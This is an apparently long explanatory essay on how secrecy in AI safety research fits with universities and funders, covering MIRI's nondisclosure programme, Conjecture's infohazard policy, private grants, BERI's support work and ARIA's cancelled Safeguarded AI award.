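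The difficult part of running MIRI's 2017 programme at a university would be its default of secrecy. Suppose a professor at an American university ran the programme with two doctoral students. She could spend years on the subject, hold private brainstorming sessions and show drafts to a few trusted colleagues. But Stanford, for example, does not let students start a thesis that has a substantial chance of ending up secret. If results stayed private unless somebody made a case for release, almost every thesis in the programme would carry that risk. The students would need separate projects that the group had agreed from the start to publish.

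MIRI could set one default for all its employees. A professor could ask the postdoctoral researcher in her group to keep a result private, but probably could not order her to. Arizona State's policy, for instance, gives investigators the right to publish. The group's results would stay private only as long as every member agreed, and the postdoctoral researcher would soon need papers to get her next job. The arrangement might work best for a few tenured professors without students.

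The programme would have been harder to host in England, where universities should disseminate what they learn under charity guidance. MIRI's independence did not exempt it from American export rules, which cover charities as well as universities. Tax law does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. MIRI, which has the same charitable exemption as private American universities, still had it more than five years after announcing the policy.

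### The failure of the programme and the turn to policy

In 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's secrecy would at least give other researchers data about the consequences of such a policy. The result two years later was hard to interpret. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others moved to new experiments.

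Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy as a cause. Secrecy could have contributed to poor execution or a mistaken theory, since an outside critic might have suggested a better way of working or noticed a theoretical flaw, but it could not have made the problem harder. His account therefore does not show whether secrecy ruined a promising programme or made no difference.

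The policy did not obviously speed up MIRI's research. In 2018 MIRI had expected "a significant net speed-up", but in 2020 it gave slow progress as part of the reason for losing hope. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, but nobody can tell without a similar open programme to compare it with.

It is also unclear whether secrecy prevented any harm. A programme that largely failed may have had few dangerous insights to protect, although a failed alignment method could still contain ideas useful for building AI. The 2020 account described the programme's aim but not the technical details of what MIRI had tried. Other researchers therefore learned that the approach had disappointed MIRI, but not which versions to avoid. Even results that were safe to release might have saved another researcher a few years.

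The employee who answered donors in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that a research push involving many people had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but he probably meant the programme that began in 2017. He called the Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, a "slam dunk" because others had adopted many of its ideas. Much of that team's work was public.

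Judging research by whether outsiders adopt it always favours published work, because people can adopt an idea only after they have heard of it. The 2017 programme was also a more speculative attempt to replace the foundations of machine learning, so the difference may not be due to openness.

In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected. Neither reason was a judgment on confidential research, but the change meant that much more of MIRI's work was for a wide audience, including a book and a draft international treaty. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff and was itself supporting only a small amount of technical alignment research.

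### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a start-up that also worked on alignment, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. But it defines the hazard broadly. It includes, for example, Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training AI faster, because news of that interest could draw attention to the technique.

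The policy puts each project at one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Specified groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | All project members agree to make it public, with approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
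| Public | Anyone | Already open |

The coordinator is Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, and he knows about every secret and private project. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. But anyone who wants to make an existing project secret must make the case for it, and Leahy must agree. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still recruiting outsiders to advise on making private projects public. It named Yudkowsky and Hubinger among the people it had in mind.

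To add someone to a secret, a member first asks the project leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto someone even if the whole team supports them. Because he can see all the projects, he can consider risks that individual teams cannot see, but this role gives him a great deal of power. He also decides whether a leak was deliberate, and an employee found to have leaked deliberately loses their job. If Leahy himself is the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession judges the case.

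Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff because "trust does not scale". If 30 people each independently have a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the probability that all of them do so is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. With five people instead of 30, the probability at 90 per cent reliability would be about 59 per cent.

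These calculations and the policy both deal more with careless colleagues than with spies. The policy's examples include a researcher who hears an exciting idea over coffee and wants to reply with something secret, and an employee who shares a document without realising that its editing history still contains deleted passages. It recommends talking rather than writing and warns against boasting to romantic partners. These measures would not stop an intruder who broke into the company's computers. Conjecture covered that threat in separate security rules and left the details out of the published version. The written lists of who knows each secret could help a spy, but Conjecture accepted this as a minor risk because staff needed to know whom they could talk to.

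The company also worried that loneliness would lead to leaks. Most of its employees socialised mainly with colleagues, and much of that time was spent talking about their work. It considered giving people on secret projects some open work as well, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but guaranteed neither. It also wanted to avoid hiring people who found it hard to keep secrets.

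Conjecture's website still carried the policy in August 2026, but this does not show that its staff still follow it. The policy calls for a review every quarter.

A university laboratory could use the three labels for its members' own unpublished drafts, but much of the rest of Conjecture's policy would conflict with campus rules. The policy lets a single project member block publication indefinitely, and the outside advisers can do the same if too few of them approve. Employees sign non-disclosure agreements that restate these terms. A university that guarantees its researchers the right to publish could hardly dismiss one for publishing, and a student not on a secret project's list could not participate fully in the group's work.

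## Private grants and outside support for university researchers

MIRI and Conjecture could set their own secrecy rules because they employed their researchers directly. University researchers can still get money or help that doesn't go through the grants office. The Long-Term Future Fund paid individuals, many of them students. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity in California, hires people and buys services for university research groups. In both cases, the university usually has no sponsored grant, so it signs no terms and collects no overhead. Its other rules still apply. Most people seem to use these routes for reasons that have little to do with dangerous results.

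### Grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and let a small team of managers choose the recipients. It was part of EA Funds, a grant-making organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds has announced that it is closing the fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team.

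Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, wanted to do a three-year doctorate at Cambridge on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and AGI. He applied after the usual deadline for university funding and would have had to wait another year for it. The Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay up to $150,000 for his tuition and living expenses, according to its grant report *November 2020* (2020). He would return part of the grant if he won money elsewhere.

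The fund published his name, his topic and an extract from his application. The grant solved a problem with Cambridge's calendar and was unrelated to the university's publication rules.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a similar case. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science because Britain had little doctoral funding for foreigners after Brexit, and the deadlines for the rest were too early for him. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, was often reluctant to pay for doctorates. Good candidates can usually find money elsewhere, so a small fund's applicants are disproportionately people whom other funders have rejected. This worried Gleave less in Elders's case, because Elders was ineligible for most other funding.

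A university sees a student like Ngo much as it sees one on an outside scholarship. It still supervises the student and examines the thesis, whoever pays the student's living costs. A donor could privately ask a student to keep a result confidential without any grants officer seeing the request, but the student would still need a thesis that examiners could read.

Professors have less freedom to take money personally. The University of California, for example, has long required staff who draw a university salary or use its facilities to submit research proposals through its contracts and grants office. A funder who wants to help a professor therefore usually has to pay the university or buy her something she needs.

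A funder can pay a university without having much control over the work. The Long-Term Future Fund gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety group at Cambridge, for doctoral students and for computers, which were scarce in his department. It left the money unrestricted so that he could make quick offers to students who had deadlines elsewhere. Gleave accepted that Krueger might spend it on a student the fund would not have chosen. An unrestricted grant like this is close to a gift and would not include a secrecy clause.

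The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, has funded both universities and individuals. Its *CLR Fund* page lists a $251,060 grant to the University of Michigan for Michael Wellman's research on bargaining between AI agents, alongside many smaller payments to individuals. The charity will pay a university overhead of at most 10 per cent of direct costs, a fifth of what a 50 per cent rate would bring in, so a university that relies on overhead may not want such a grant. Overhead isn't an issue when the charity pays a student's fees directly.

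### Anonymous grants and grants without a report

The Long-Term Future Fund's early reports described each grant at length and sometimes frankly criticized the recipient's plans. By late 2020, the fund's managers had heard that this might discourage applicants. They already showed each report to the recipient before publishing it. They now also offered to refer people to private donors who published no reports, and said they might make an anonymous grant themselves.

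The fund's managers made the first anonymous grant that November. It provided up to $40,000 to a doctoral student in technical AI safety whose university salary was low enough to interfere with research; the student could not afford a new laptop, for instance. The student strongly preferred not to have a personalised public report. The managers conceded that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold them to account, so they asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review the grant. Shah thought it clearly good enough to fund. His main concern was that the student might leave the field after graduating. All the managers had approved the grant, and none had a conflict of interest.

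The next report included two more anonymous grants, worth about $75,000 together. The fund had also referred two applications, worth $120,000 in total, to private funders, and its donors learned only that total.

In December 2021 EA Funds made public reports optional for everyone. Several people had said they were not applying because of the reports. A grantee might, for example, worry about future job prospects or want money for mental health support without everyone knowing. The fund's representative thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency, and admitted that even the earlier anonymous reports had probably contained more detail than people would like.

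Some donors objected. One proposed that the fund publish the type of each private grant without the name, so that donors could at least see what they were funding. The objections grew sharper after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. One commenter asked why the public should trust an organisation that did not say how it spent its money.

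In reply to earlier complaints, an interim head of EA Funds said that private grants were referred to private funders, so that ordinary donors would not pay for projects they could not see. The fund's later figures do not fit this account well. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked that their grants not be publicly reported. The fund paid out 327 grants in that time, so about one in six went unreported. It referred only two applications to other funders.

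The donor's compromise seems to have caught on afterwards. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, which covers the eleven months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted 25 grantees who wanted their reports anonymised and 13 who wanted no report. About two-thirds of those who asked for privacy were willing to let donors see an anonymised report.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also leaves some recipients anonymous in its public list of grants. The list includes two such grants for university courses, of $25,000 and $35,911, and one of $7,200 for someone to think about their career. The recipients asked the charity not to publish their details, but it knows who they are.

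Only a small minority of the people who asked the Long-Term Future Fund for privacy did so because of information hazards. Most seem not to have wanted a search for their name to turn up their income or a link to effective altruism. The number of private grants is therefore a poor measure of how much confidential research the fund supported.

### Who pays, who is paid and what was found

A private grant can hide the funder's name, the recipient's name or the findings, and hiding one does not hide the others. MIRI withheld most of its findings, while Open Philanthropy published its support for MIRI. The anonymous student's funder was public, and nothing in the report suggests that the research was confidential. A university would object to a hidden funder even if a professor published all her results.

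The main reason for disclosing outside support is conflict of interest. A professor who tests a company's AI model may judge it more harshly if a competitor is paying her, or more kindly if the company itself is. Her university can manage the conflict, for instance by having someone else check the results, but only if it knows about the payment. Readers need the same information to judge the paper. Medical journals commonly ask authors to declare all financial support for the work, and NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to declare funding and competing interests.

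Funding declarations make it harder to keep a grant private, especially when the grant supports a particular result. Suppose a doctoral student receives $30,000 from a named fund that agrees not to publish her name. If the money paid for the experiments in her next paper, she has to name the fund in an honest funding statement, and the paper then identifies her as a grantee. She could publish without revealing the grant only if it paid for something else, such as her rent, and the journal didn't ask about that kind of support.

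Since January 2021, US law has required researchers named in an application for federal research money to disclose the amount, type and source of all their current and pending research support, including private funding. This covers money paid directly to the researcher as well as money paid to the university. It also covers some in-kind support, including equipment and the use of someone else's employees, if it directly supports the research and requires a commitment of the researcher's time. Agencies use the disclosures to look for conflicts and to check that researchers haven't promised the same hours to two sponsors. Gifts are generally exempt if the donor expects nothing in return.

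The disclosure goes to the agency, which does not normally publish it, so a donor could be named on the form and still remain anonymous to the public. But the professor can't name a donor whose identity she doesn't know.

MIT's dealings with the financier Jeffrey Epstein show why universities distrust anonymity even for gifts. Epstein pleaded guilty to sex offences involving a minor in 2008. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate his donations and published the firm's report in January 2020. The firm found ten donations between 2002 and 2017, totalling $850,000. Nine, worth $750,000, came after his conviction, and $525,000 of that went to the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research laboratory.

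Three MIT vice-presidents learned of Jeffrey Epstein's donations to the Media Lab in 2013. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they improvised one and let the laboratory take his money if the gifts stayed small and unpublicised. They did not want him to use MIT's name to repair his reputation. The secrecy also meant that students and most of the faculty did not know about the gifts and could not object. The investigators found no breach of policy but called the decision a serious error of judgement.

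The harm from Epstein's gifts came from concealing the donor. The gifts did not require anybody to hide a finding, so a strict rule on publication would not have prevented that harm. Stanford's exception for anonymous gifts would not screen out a donor like Epstein unless somebody at the university knew the donor's identity and was willing to refuse the gift.

The investigators also found that one professor had received a personal gift of $60,000 from Epstein in about 2005, deposited it in his personal bank account and not told MIT. A university familiar with this case is likely to question a safety funder's personal payments to a professor, even if the funder has good reasons for them.

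### How a funder judges unpublished work

A university hiring committee can refuse to count work it can't read, but a funder who believes some research should stay secret needs another way to judge the people who do it.

In December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, a donor asked the Long-Term Future Fund's managers how they would evaluate research that nobody would show them. They replied in the question session *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?* that they generally had no access to such work, although a manager might hear about some of it in private conversation. So far they had judged organisations by the quality of their past research and their staff. They might also consider whether the general direction of the secret work was sensible. One manager thought that AI safety needed deconfusion, accepted that publishing it could be hazardous,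 and considered MIRI one of the most competent groups to do it. If a decision depended on what the private research contained, the managers would probably ask to see it.

Even public work can be too hard for a funder to assess. In 2020 the fund gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work on alignment MIRI had helped publish. Oliver Habryka, who managed the grant, wrote that he had not managed to fully understand her research agenda. He relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, nearly all of whom thought her approach worth pursuing. Those referees could read dozens of her posts, but the only informed referees for a secret project might be the applicant's own colleagues.

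In 2019 Habryka complained that people in biosecurity were often reluctant to explain how they had reached their views, so he could not evaluate their reasoning. He feared an information cascade, in which each person adopts a belief because others hold it and nobody passes on the evidence. He nevertheless recommended a grant to David Manheim, who had worked on biological risks. Habryka was not excited by the proposed project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement, partly because Manheim explained his thinking openly online. Without that record Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, and he would have hesitated to recommend another if Manheim had stopped taking part in public discussion.

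By this standard, researchers should build a record of open publication before they keep their work secret. MIRI had published papers for years when it stopped releasing most of its results. A new doctoral student has no such record, and may never build one if she starts with a confidential project. Her best chance of meeting the standard is probably to have a referee read her work in confidence. The fund's use of Rohin Shah is a partial precedent, although he was checking the case for a grant and not a secret result.

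The checks after a grant are weaker. The Long-Term Future Fund required every grantee to report how they had spent the money, and its managers examined past work closely when a grantee applied for a renewal. But many grants were too small to justify the cost of a proper evaluation. If a student spends $20,000 on a private project and never applies again, probably nobody outside the project will find out whether it was any good.

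### BERI and help in kind

BERI began in February 2017 with a volunteer director, two part-time staff and a few contractors. Its mission is to improve humanity's chances of surviving and flourishing in the long term, and it set out to do this by helping researchers already working on the problem. Its first main partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

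BERI had already helped CHAI twice before writing its 2017 funding proposal. It hired an event coordinator for a conference that CHAI had planned at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were unavailable. It also lent CHAI a web developer, who usually made requested changes the same day. A student had previously maintained the website.

The arrangement works roughly as follows:

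1. A research group tells BERI about something it needs and cannot easily get through its university.
2. BERI's director, with advice from others, considers how much the help would achieve and whether the group could get it elsewhere.
3. BERI hires a contractor or part-time employee, normally for a trial of about two months before any larger job.
4. BERI pays that person, who does the work for the group.

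The proposal was for $403,890 over a year and a half. Of this, $162,490 was for BERI's running costs and $241,400 was for people to work with CHAI. The jobs included an illustrator, a typesetter and a machine learning engineer. The engineer would reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and help CHAI release its software as open source. BERI pointed out that such tasks do little for a young academic's career but are useful experience for someone going into industry.

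Open Philanthropy granted the full amount in July 2017. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. Open Philanthropy later paid BERI to support other university groups, including $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory and $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Long-Term Future Fund sent $60,000 through BERI to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

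BERI's stated purpose was speed and flexibility, not secrecy. It did plan to share some records about its own service only with funders, such as which requests it had turned down and how satisfied researchers were. The proposal included no offer to keep anyone's research confidential, and an engineer hired to release software to the public would have made CHAI's work more open.

### What a professor still owes her university

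A safety funder might still want to use this kind of outside body for confidential work. Suppose a Berkeley professor wants to find out whether an AI model can plan a cyberattack. A charity like BERI pays an engineer to build the test on rented computers, and the charity's donor wants only six people to see the results. The university receives no money and signs no agreement.

The first difficulty is the researcher's time. If she accepts an engineer's help, she is still doing her ordinary job, with better support, so it doesn't count as outside work. But the research is then university research, and she has no authority to promise the donor a veto over it. If she instead treats the project as private work for the charity, the University of California's rules on outside activities apply. Professors on academic-year appointments can spend up to 39 days a year on such activities, about one day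 a week, and need advance approval to do research or run a grant at an outside organisation. BERI's first director, a full-time AI safety researcher, wanted to spend at most one day a week managing the charity.

Ownership of intellectual property depends on who did what and where. University of California employees must assign to the university any inventions they make in their jobs or while using its research facilities. If the professor devises the test in her campus laboratory, the university will probably own any patent on it, even though the charity paid the engineer. Under American copyright law, a contractor normally owns the code he writes unless he signs it away. The professor, the engineer and the charity would therefore need a written agreement before they started, and they couldn't ask the university to join it without revealing the project. A group that plans to publish its code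 as open source, as CHAI did, has much less to agree on about ownership.

She also couldn't use the laboratory freely for a private project, because universities usually restrict the use of their staff, equipment and computers for such work. Renting computers elsewhere would avoid some of these restrictions, but running even one experiment on the campus cluster could bring the project back under university rules. She would probably have to list the engineer as in-kind support in her next federal application if his work took up her research time. She probably wouldn't have to list an event coordinator who set out chairs for a conference.

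Because the donor restricts publication, export controls could apply to the project even off campus, and somebody would have to check whether a foreign engineer or reader needed a licence.

The clearest limit is on involving students. A professor has power over her students' grades, references and funding, so universities commonly forbid her to have them work on a private project she directs, or require someone else to approve it. A student who did join could not safely use the results in her thesis while the donor controlled them. The professor could give the student an open project on the same subject and leave the confidential test to the engineer, but she would then know things about the subject that she could not tell the student.

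## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a research programme that universities could not host

BERI supported research that stayed in universities, but in 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, barred universities from hosting one part of its Safeguarded AI programme. It invited them instead to set up separate organisations that could host the work.

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to fund research at the edge of what is scientifically and technologically possible. The agency committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. Universities were excluded from only one award, worth £18 million, and won money from other parts of the programme.

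### What the programme set out to build

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to use powerful AI in places where a mistake could be disastrous, such as an electricity grid, without having to trust the AI itself. For a grid, the process outlined in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals that opened on 2 April 2025, would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe.
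2. A far more capable AI, which would be unsafe to use directly, works in isolation. It designs a control system for the grid, along with a proof that the design meets the safety statement if the model is right.
3. A separate program checks the proof. Because the model is uncertain, the proof may show only that the chance of an unsafe event is below some limit.
4. The grid runs on the control system that passed the check and never deals with the powerful AI. If a later safety check fails, a more cautious backup takes over.

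ARIA divided the work into three parts. The first would produce the mathematical languages and open-source software, the second the machine learning, and the third the applications. Universities did much of the theory in the first part. They led 16 of the 22 theory projects on the programme's tooling page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. (The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy led one of the other six.)

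The machine learning part was more sensitive because it involved building very capable AI. A team would further train a copy of a leading AI model for four jobs: building models of the world, drawing consistent conclusions from them, proving that plans are safe, and training control systems. ARIA warned that success would bring "substantial misuse risks". It gave no example, but an AI that can work out how to keep a power grid stable could presumably also work out how to bring it down.

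### How the secrecy terms developed

ARIA's revised overall plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (August 2024), dropped the formal subdivisions of the machine learning part because the agency now expected to fund all of it through one award. A single award also makes security easier, because only one organisation has to be guarded.

The same month, ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) sought people and organisations who might help create a non-profit to do the work. It is the most explicit of the agency's documents about secrecy. The work would take place in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of "most concrete algorithmic ideas" and of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy of the model. ARIA thought the organisation should protect most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets rather than file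 patent applications, which normally become public. It also expected that "much research will not be public by default", but wanted the organisation to share information with foreign partners where their joint safety depended on it.

MIRI had voluntarily adopted much the same default in 2018, but ARIA was making it a condition of funding, which most university grants offices would treat as a publication restriction.

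A later version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, kept the wording on secrecy and added the figure of £18 million. ("TA2" stands for Technical Area 2, the agency's name for the machine learning part.)

The April 2025 call split the competition into two phases. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months planning an organisation. ARIA would then award the £18 million to one organisation, or to none if it was not confident enough in any. It wanted security strong enough to stop the new capabilities from "proliferating unintentionally and irreversibly". It also wanted a robust process for reviewing every release decision, whether it concerned a paper, a commercial licence or the model weights.

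Outsiders would test that process, and ARIA was still selecting and negotiating with them when the call opened. The six teams it funded had backgrounds ranging from law to philosophy, and would study how AI systems fit into society. Part of their job was to look for weaknesses in how the new organisation decided on release and publication. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists academics at Birmingham and Warwick among them, so university researchers could help test the secrecy arrangements even though their universities could not host the research itself.

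ARIA's second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June and offered the £18 million. It kept the secure environment and referred applicants to a RAND report on protecting model weights, but no longer stated a preference for trade secrets. Applicants could propose their own rules on intellectual property, and had to explain how they would decide when to release an invention openly in the public interest. The call therefore left open how much the organisation would publish. A bidder could perhaps have offered to publish most of its findings and guard only the weights and the riskiest methods.

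### Why ARIA excluded universities

Both calls excluded for-profit companies and "universities directly hosting" the work from receiving the award. In a footnote, ARIA explained that it did not expect either kind of organisation to meet its standards for "robust organisational governance and security". It did not claim to have examined any particular university, and it did not mention universities' rules on publication.

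ARIA's concern about companies was probably that future profits could compromise their mission, since it asked every applicant how they would prevent this. Its concern about universities is less clear, because the footnote does not separate governance from security. Governance looks harder to fix. The award required a diverse board whose "sole mission" was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society at large. A university's governing body could not have that as its sole mission, because it is also responsible for teaching, buildings and pensions. Security is more a matter of money and effort, and some of the American universities surveyed in the 2000s already had secure facilities for restricted research.

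The rule considered whether a laboratory was legally separate from a university, not its distance from campus. It would have excluded a laboratory like Lincoln, which MIT runs, and allowed one like Draper, which is independent.

An English university might have had trouble accepting the award even if ARIA had let it apply. The Charity Commission expects universities to disseminate useful research, and a programme that keeps much of its research private by default fits badly with that. A university could have argued that it would publish eventually, or that releasing dangerous methods would do more harm than good, but none had to because ARIA had already ruled universities out. This is a documented case of a funder deciding that universities were the wrong place for sensitive AI safety work, though it doesn't show that a university would have refused the money.

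### The non-profit that a university could create

Universities could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit, alone or with partners. Under ARIA's definition, the non-profit could share a university's name, staff and money, and the two could license inventions to each other. But the non-profit had to have its own board and legal structure. AI companies and businesses that run critical infrastructure could do the same.

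The agency's examples for universities were the Francis Crick Institute, which does biomedical research in London, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Universities helped to found both. They are good examples of the legal form, but neither exists mainly to do confidential research, so they provide little evidence of how well a secretive institute would work with its parent universities.

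ARIA gave applicants nine sets of questions about the organisation rather than prescribing a constitution, and admitted that it did not know what the best governance would look like. Applicants had to explain, for example, who would choose and replace board members and what would motivate them to do the job properly. They also had to say how they would make features such as non-profit status as hard as possible to change later, and how they would stop inventions from being diverted from the original mission through a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence. The last question would be awkward for a university, since a spin-off company is one of the usual ways to make money from academic research.

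The choice of legal form would also have affected how much the non-profit could keep secret. ARIA's suggestions included charitable bodies and community interest companies, which are businesses set up to benefit the public. A charity would have to show that its research benefited the public, and would probably face some of the same pressure to share its results as a university. A community interest company cannot be a charity and would have more freedom to keep its results private. But the parent university would remain a charity, and would have to justify any money or staff time it gave to research that might never be published.

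Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources, equal to 20 per cent of ARIA's £18 million, which brought the total to at least £21.6 million for 2026 and 2027. The extra money would pay for non-research costs and help the organisation become independent of ARIA. A parent university or an AI company could presumably have supplied it. But a company that paid might expect some influence over an organisation whose board was supposed to serve the public. ARIA asked applicants how they would get enough money and computing power without weakening their governance.

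Bids closed on 1 October, only 14 weeks after the call opened, although anyone who had read the April call knew roughly what to expect. A university whose committees had to approve a new legal body, a board and £3.6 million would probably have found the deadline harder to meet than a small founding team would.

### Professors and students who work in both places

Suppose a British university had won the award and opened its non-profit a mile from campus. A computer science professor works there three days a week and spends the other two at the university, where she supervises a doctoral student.

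Some of the usual conflicts would disappear. The non-profit would receive the grant, so the university would not have to accept a sponsor's secrecy terms. The non-profit's board would decide whether to release the results of the professor's three days there, and she would have agreed to this when she took the job. The university would not need to guard its own buildings, and it could still promise its staff the right to publish what they did on campus.

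The harder problem is keeping the two jobs apart, because ARIA wanted to protect ideas as well as files. Guards, locked rooms and isolated computers can keep the weights inside a building, but the professor may still remember on campus a training method she saw work at the non-profit. If her student proposes something similar, she could give something away by encouraging him, steering him elsewhere or even saying nothing. If he then publishes the idea, the non-profit may suspect a leak even though he thought of it himself. The simplest precaution would be to keep her campus research well away from her secret research, but then the university would gain much less from its connection with the non-profit.

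The non-profit and the university would also need to settle who owned inventions, because ARIA wanted them to stay with the non-profit and its mission. If a professor worked on the same ideas for both employers, both could have a claim. They could divide the rights by contract, and ARIA's definition of affiliation allowed them to license technology to each other. But a licence for a secret method would be of little use to a university that wanted to teach or publish it.

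None of the nine sets of questions was about students. The safest arrangement would be to keep the student on the programme's open work, such as the mathematical languages, and out of the secure building. But the open and closed parts were not fully separate, because the machine learning organisation was due to sign off the requirements for some of the open-source software in May 2026 and to take over maintaining the code in 2027. The student could guess something about the closed team's methods from a requirement alone, for example if the team asked for a checker that could handle proofs a thousand times longer than usual. Somebody would have to decide how much to tell him about why it was needed.

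The funding ran only until the end of 2027, after which a postdoctoral researcher employed by the non-profit would need another job and could show employers only the work the board had chosen to release. ARIA asked how the organisation would set incentives for its staff. The organisation could answer by guaranteeing them open projects, but ARIA did not require this.

Nationality might also have affected who could work at the non-profit. ARIA welcomed international cooperation, particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects. ARIA also invited non-British applicants willing to move to the UK, so the non-profit would not have been closed to foreigners. A university that created it would still have to consider whether all its researchers had the same chance of working there.

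### The first phase and the cancellation

By June 2025 ARIA had paid "a handful of teams" to plan an organisation, but it did not name them in its call. The best clues to their identity are in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), its spending register for July to September. Two awards under the Safeguarded AI programme lasted three months, close to the length of the planning phase. The Manufacturing Technology Centre received £99,975 and Recursive Safeguarding Ltd received £106,750. The register also lists a research payment of £25,594 to Conjecture, the start-up with three levels of secrecy, but does not give the programme.

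None of these entries mentions the machine learning part, so the match is a guess, and a weaker one for Conjecture than for the other two. Any awards ARIA signed before July would be missing from the list of new awards. A company could have been on a planning team without breaking the rules, because it could have proposed a separate non-profit to do the research. None of the three is a university, but University College London won £759,728 from the programme in the same three months for a 21-month project.

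ARIA never made the £18 million award. On 28 November 2025 it published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, which explained that the agency had stopped the selection. He said that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Each of the last four or five leading models had surprised him, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would arrive soon anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

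Dalrymple placed the decision close to the application deadline but did not give an exact date. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

Dalrymple linked the low odds of an award to the progress of AI. He did not mention secrecy, university rules or the quality of the bids, though ARIA had said in April that it would fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says only that this part of the programme was cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot".

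So nobody tested the model. No board had to decide whether to release a dangerous result, and no professor had to divide her week between the secure building and the campus. The planning teams may have worked out detailed answers to the governance questions. ARIA had told them they could publish those answers, and had kept the right to share the general ideas with other applicants. A university that wanted to try something similar would do well to ask for the answers.

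The agency moved its effort to the open-source software. In 2026 it also dropped its plan for a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. Its explanation on the main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, is more relevant to secrecy than Dalrymple's. ARIA said that the pace of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology can serve both harmful and beneficial ends.) If dangerous AI is going to be openly available anyway, there is less reason to pay for a secure building to house one version of it. That argument is weaker for an algorithmic idea that nobody else has had, and ARIA made the remark about the applications, not about the cancelled award.

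The agency has since given £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. Another call for proposals opened in September 2026, and this time universities can apply directly.

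## What current AI safety grants ask of universities

ARIA excluded universities from one award, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), another British government body, has invited them to apply for several. AISI tests advanced AI systems and funds outside research. According to AISI's *Grants* page, its first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, chose 20 projects. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and the larger Alignment Project followed that July. The terms of these programmes suggest that a safety researcher with a dangerous result is more likely to have a funder who wants it published than one who wants it kept secret.

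### A duty to publish

The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from the effects of AI, for example in hospitals, banks or power grids. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI's answers for applicants, universities receive the money on the standard terms of UK Research and Innovation, a large public funder of British research, with a few additions.

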